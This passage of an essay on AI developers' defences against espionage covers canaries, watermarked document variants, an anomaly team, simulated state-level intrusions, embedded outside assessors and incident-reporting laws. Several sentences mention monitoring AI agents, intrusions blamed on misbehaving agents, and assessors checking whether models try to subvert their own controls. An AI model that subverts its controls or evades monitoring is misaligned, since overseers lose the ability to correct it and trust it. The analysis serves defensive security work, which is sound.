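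The training setting is a weaker canary because a rival might choose the same number by chance. Suppose the number has a one in five chance of appearing in a rival's published work after a theft, and a one in a thousand chance without one. Finding it there would raise a 5 per cent suspicion of theft to 91 per cent, but not finding it would lower the suspicion only to 4 per cent. The number could be missing even after a theft, because a thief who tests the recipe may discard the odd setting, and a government that uses the recipe in secret will publish nothing.

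A company can also give each reader a different version of a document. Six details with two variants each make 2⁶ = 64 versions, enough for all 40 researchers. If a leak reveals only three of the details, 8 of the 64 versions still fit, which leaves about five researchers on average. The variants can show whose copy leaked, but someone else may have stolen it. The hackers at Nortel used the chief executive's password, so a marked document would have pointed to him.

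Brass-Gershovich and colleagues place canaries at the fourth of their five levels of security, but a fake key costs almost nothing, so a developer can plant one before reaching that level. A false training recipe is more expensive, because an employee may waste computing time on it. Someone also has to keep a list of what is false, and that list would be valuable to a spy.

### One team that sees every anomaly

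Nobody in Germany seems to have had all four reports that foreign services were attacking Enigma. The Atlantic Section in Washington, by contrast, kept one running list of suspicious cases. An AI developer could keep a similar list with only three to five people, who would receive reports of every anomaly from the security, personnel, legal and research departments, and from the people who monitor its AI agents.

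The difficulty is that compartmentation is meant to stop anyone from seeing everything. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle for protecting training methods, which are spread across documents, conversations and people's memories. At the lowest security level, managers share sensitive work only with people who need it. At higher levels, the company gives each compartment a codeword and a list of authorized people, then separate encryption keys, and finally a separate building and staff.

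The compartment scheme also contains part of the solution. Under it, the company logs transfers between compartments and collects the logs centrally, and at the highest level requests pass through administrators who may know who is asking but not the technical content. An anomaly team could work the same way, learning that someone had copied 900 files from a compartment at three in the morning but not what the files contained.

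Sometimes an investigation requires checking the content of compartmented files. The Atlantic Section, for example, could not prove its case until it compared the German messages with the Allied ones. When this happens, someone already cleared for the compartment could make the comparison, or the head of the compartment could open a few files for the team.

The team would be an ideal post for a mole, as the CIA's Counterintelligence Center was for Ames. At least two people should therefore see each anomaly, and someone outside the team should keep a copy of the list and review who has searched it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also recommend compulsory holidays and job rotation, so that a substitute might notice anything the usual person has been hiding.

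### Attacks with a state's resources

A realistic attack test can correct an organization that underestimates its enemy, as German cipher specialists underestimated theirs. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) recommends that AI developers hire outside attackers to imitate the adversaries they face, and defines five security levels by the attacker each should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later added measures for protecting training methods.

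| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of the measures added in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Intrusion detection |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Sharing sensitive research only with those who need it |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | No personal devices; screening of new staff |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Canaries; separate encryption keys for each compartment |
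| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | No remote work; possibly living quarters on site |

In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading developers were finishing level 2 or moving into level 3, with a few starting on level 4. No developer publishes its level, so outsiders mostly have to guess. In 2024, RAND thought that nobody could yet protect an internet-connected model from the most capable states, and that the necessary measures might take about five years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* now provides a first version of detailed requirements for the top level.

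A state's main advantage is its stock of software flaws that the makers do not know about. RAND puts the market price of one at $10,000 to $2.5 million and cites an earlier finding that a typical one goes undetected by outsiders for five years. A defence that works against an attacker with two of these flaws may fail against an attacker with fifty. Few private testers could buy fifty, but a developer can imitate the effect by giving testers a starting point inside the network, such as a server they control or an engineer's credentials.

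A test intrusion is more useful for showing how staff interpret the signs than for showing whether an attacker can get in, since a well-equipped one usually will. If only a few managers know about the test, the company can afterwards compare the reasons its analysts gave for closing each alert with what the testers were doing. If the analysts attributed six of the testers' ten intrusions to backups or misbehaving AI agents, the company would know that finding no intruder in its records was weak evidence that there was none. Cathedral's intrusion gave Anthropic an unplanned test of this kind.

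Such tests are expensive, and testers who can reach the weights are themselves a risk. The tests also miss spying through people, because no responsible tester could blackmail or seduce an employee. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted ranked this kind of spying as the most serious threat to training methods.

### Warnings from outside

Some evidence is available only to a government. The British found the leak in Cairo by reading German messages, and an AI developer has no lawful way to read a foreign intelligence service's messages. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, suggests that the US government share intelligence with developers and give them access to its penetration testing and personnel vetting.

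To avoid the delays at the DNC, a developer should have a named contact who confirms each warning and takes it straight to the chief executive. The government would have to give enough detail for the developer to search. It will often hesitate because the details could reveal its source, and the developer may be equally reluctant to let the government examine its network.

AI developers have also begun to let outside assessors work inside their offices. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have access like an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto the team's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce for the company's own pilot.

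These assessors mainly look for problems other than espionage. OpenAI's pilot covers safeguards, monitoring, and alignment, meaning whether its models behave as intended. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions, all about whether models try to subvert their own controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests. An assessor reading the records of AI agents might by chance notice an intruder posing as an agent.

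The assessors' access is also in dispute. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo said in early December that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might prevent Apollo from reaching a firm conclusion. A month before Anthropic's announcement, the commentator SE Gyges objected in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR was too close to the company and would have no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. That is a fair objection to treating METR as a regulator, but an assessor with no authority can still be a useful witness if it is free to publish.

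The developers could extend these arrangements to espionage without showing the assessors any more secrets. Each quarter, they could report how many anomalies their staff had closed and what share of those were closed after a test that could distinguish espionage from an innocent explanation. The assessors could check a random sample of those cases and publish the totals. Giving the assessors wider access would add risk, because each extra person with a company laptop is another target for a spy.

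### Dissent and the duty to report

In several of the cases, including the CIA's websites and Nortel, someone inside had the right explanation or a well-founded worry. A company can make such warnings harder to suppress by letting anyone who disagrees with an inquiry attach a written dissent to the findings sent to the board, which takes little effort. Dissenters are often wrong, and Angleton's mistaken suspicions hurt innocent people, so dissenters should have a right to be heard but not to have anyone punished.

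New AI laws give dissenters some protection but rarely require developers to report espionage. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they secure unreleased model weights and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. But unauthorized access to the weights, or their theft, counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The law would therefore probably not require a report if a foreign intelligence service secretly copied a model, or if the developer only suspected that one had.

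The same law protects employees who handle the risk of such incidents if they reasonably believe that the company is creating a catastrophic danger or breaking the law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally, and must pass the reports to directors every quarter. An engineer who thinks his employer has wrongly closed an alert does not clearly qualify. His best argument may be that the company has broken its published promises about securing the weights, since the law requires the company to keep those promises.

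New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered theft of weights even without an injury, if there was clear evidence that the theft increased the risk of critical harm. A reasonable belief that an incident had happened was enough to start the countdown. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law and seem to have narrowed its coverage of theft. Illinois's SB 315 is similar to both laws. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits begin in 2028 and may do more than the incident reports to uncover bad explanations, if auditors look at how staff closed their alerts.

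The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on theft. Developers that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days, whether or not anyone has been hurt. This applies even if they only suspect with reasonable likelihood that their model was involved. The code is less clear about whether they must report a breach that is itself only suspected, and signing it is voluntary.

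All these duties begin when the company discovers an incident or believes one may have happened, so they have little effect on a company that has sincerely explained the evidence away. A regular report on unexplained anomalies would avoid this problem, because the company would have to send it whatever it believed. The strictest scheme that Mitch and colleagues describe already includes quarterly risk reports, which could give a count of these anomalies.

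### False alarms, innocent staff and lost time

Most inquiries that begin with an anomaly will find no spy, and employees who have been through several may stop cooperating. A developer can reduce that risk by starting with steps that don't accuse anyone, such as replacing keys or comparing a server's software with a clean copy. It should require much stronger evidence before naming a suspect.

Surveillance of staff could do more harm. At level 4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include monitoring the content of employees' communications, searching people as they leave secure rooms and requiring some staff to disclose their relationships. Some of this might catch a mole. But an employee who expects the company to read his messages may not use them to complain that it has ignored a break-in, so heavy monitoring could undermine efforts to protect dissent.

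Suspicion can easily settle on nationality, which is weak evidence that any particular employee is a spy. Suppose a developer has 2,000 employees, 400 of them citizens of a rival country, and one spy. Even if each of those 400 is five times as likely to be the spy as each of the others, there is a 44 per cent chance that the spy is not among them, and any one of the 400 has a 1 in 720 chance of being the spy. Ames, Hanssen and Walker were all Americans who volunteered to spy. The US Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022, after several cases against scientists had collapsed and critics had accused it of bias.

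At level 5, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would restrict certain training methods to people cleared by a single country, with no routine access for foreign staff. Vetting reveals debts and hidden contacts that a company could not find by itself. But a developer that applied the restriction widely would lose many of its researchers, and those who stayed would have good reason to distrust it. Limiting what any one person can see would protect against a mole of any nationality.

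A visible inquiry may also warn the spy, as the FBI's search for a mole warned Hanssen. Replacing keys routinely helps because it doesn't reveal any suspicion. Sometimes a company will want to leave an intruder alone for a while to learn what he is after. OPM did this in 2014 and missed a second intruder, so whoever approves such a delay should set an end date at the start.

Developers will probably worry most about losing time to competitors. The first two security levels impose little burden, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect levels 4 and 5 to change how a company works by making it harder for researchers to travel, work from home or talk to other teams. Their experts disagreed more about whether the benefit of strong security was worth the burden in a particular company than about whether it was necessary or burdensome.

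Mitch and colleagues find the same conflict in regulation. Government-enforced standards would give the best protection but impose the heaviest burden, while self-regulation would impose almost no burden but leave security uneven. A common standard would at least keep careful American developers from falling behind careless domestic rivals. It would not slow foreign competitors, although good security would make it harder for them to catch up by stealing.
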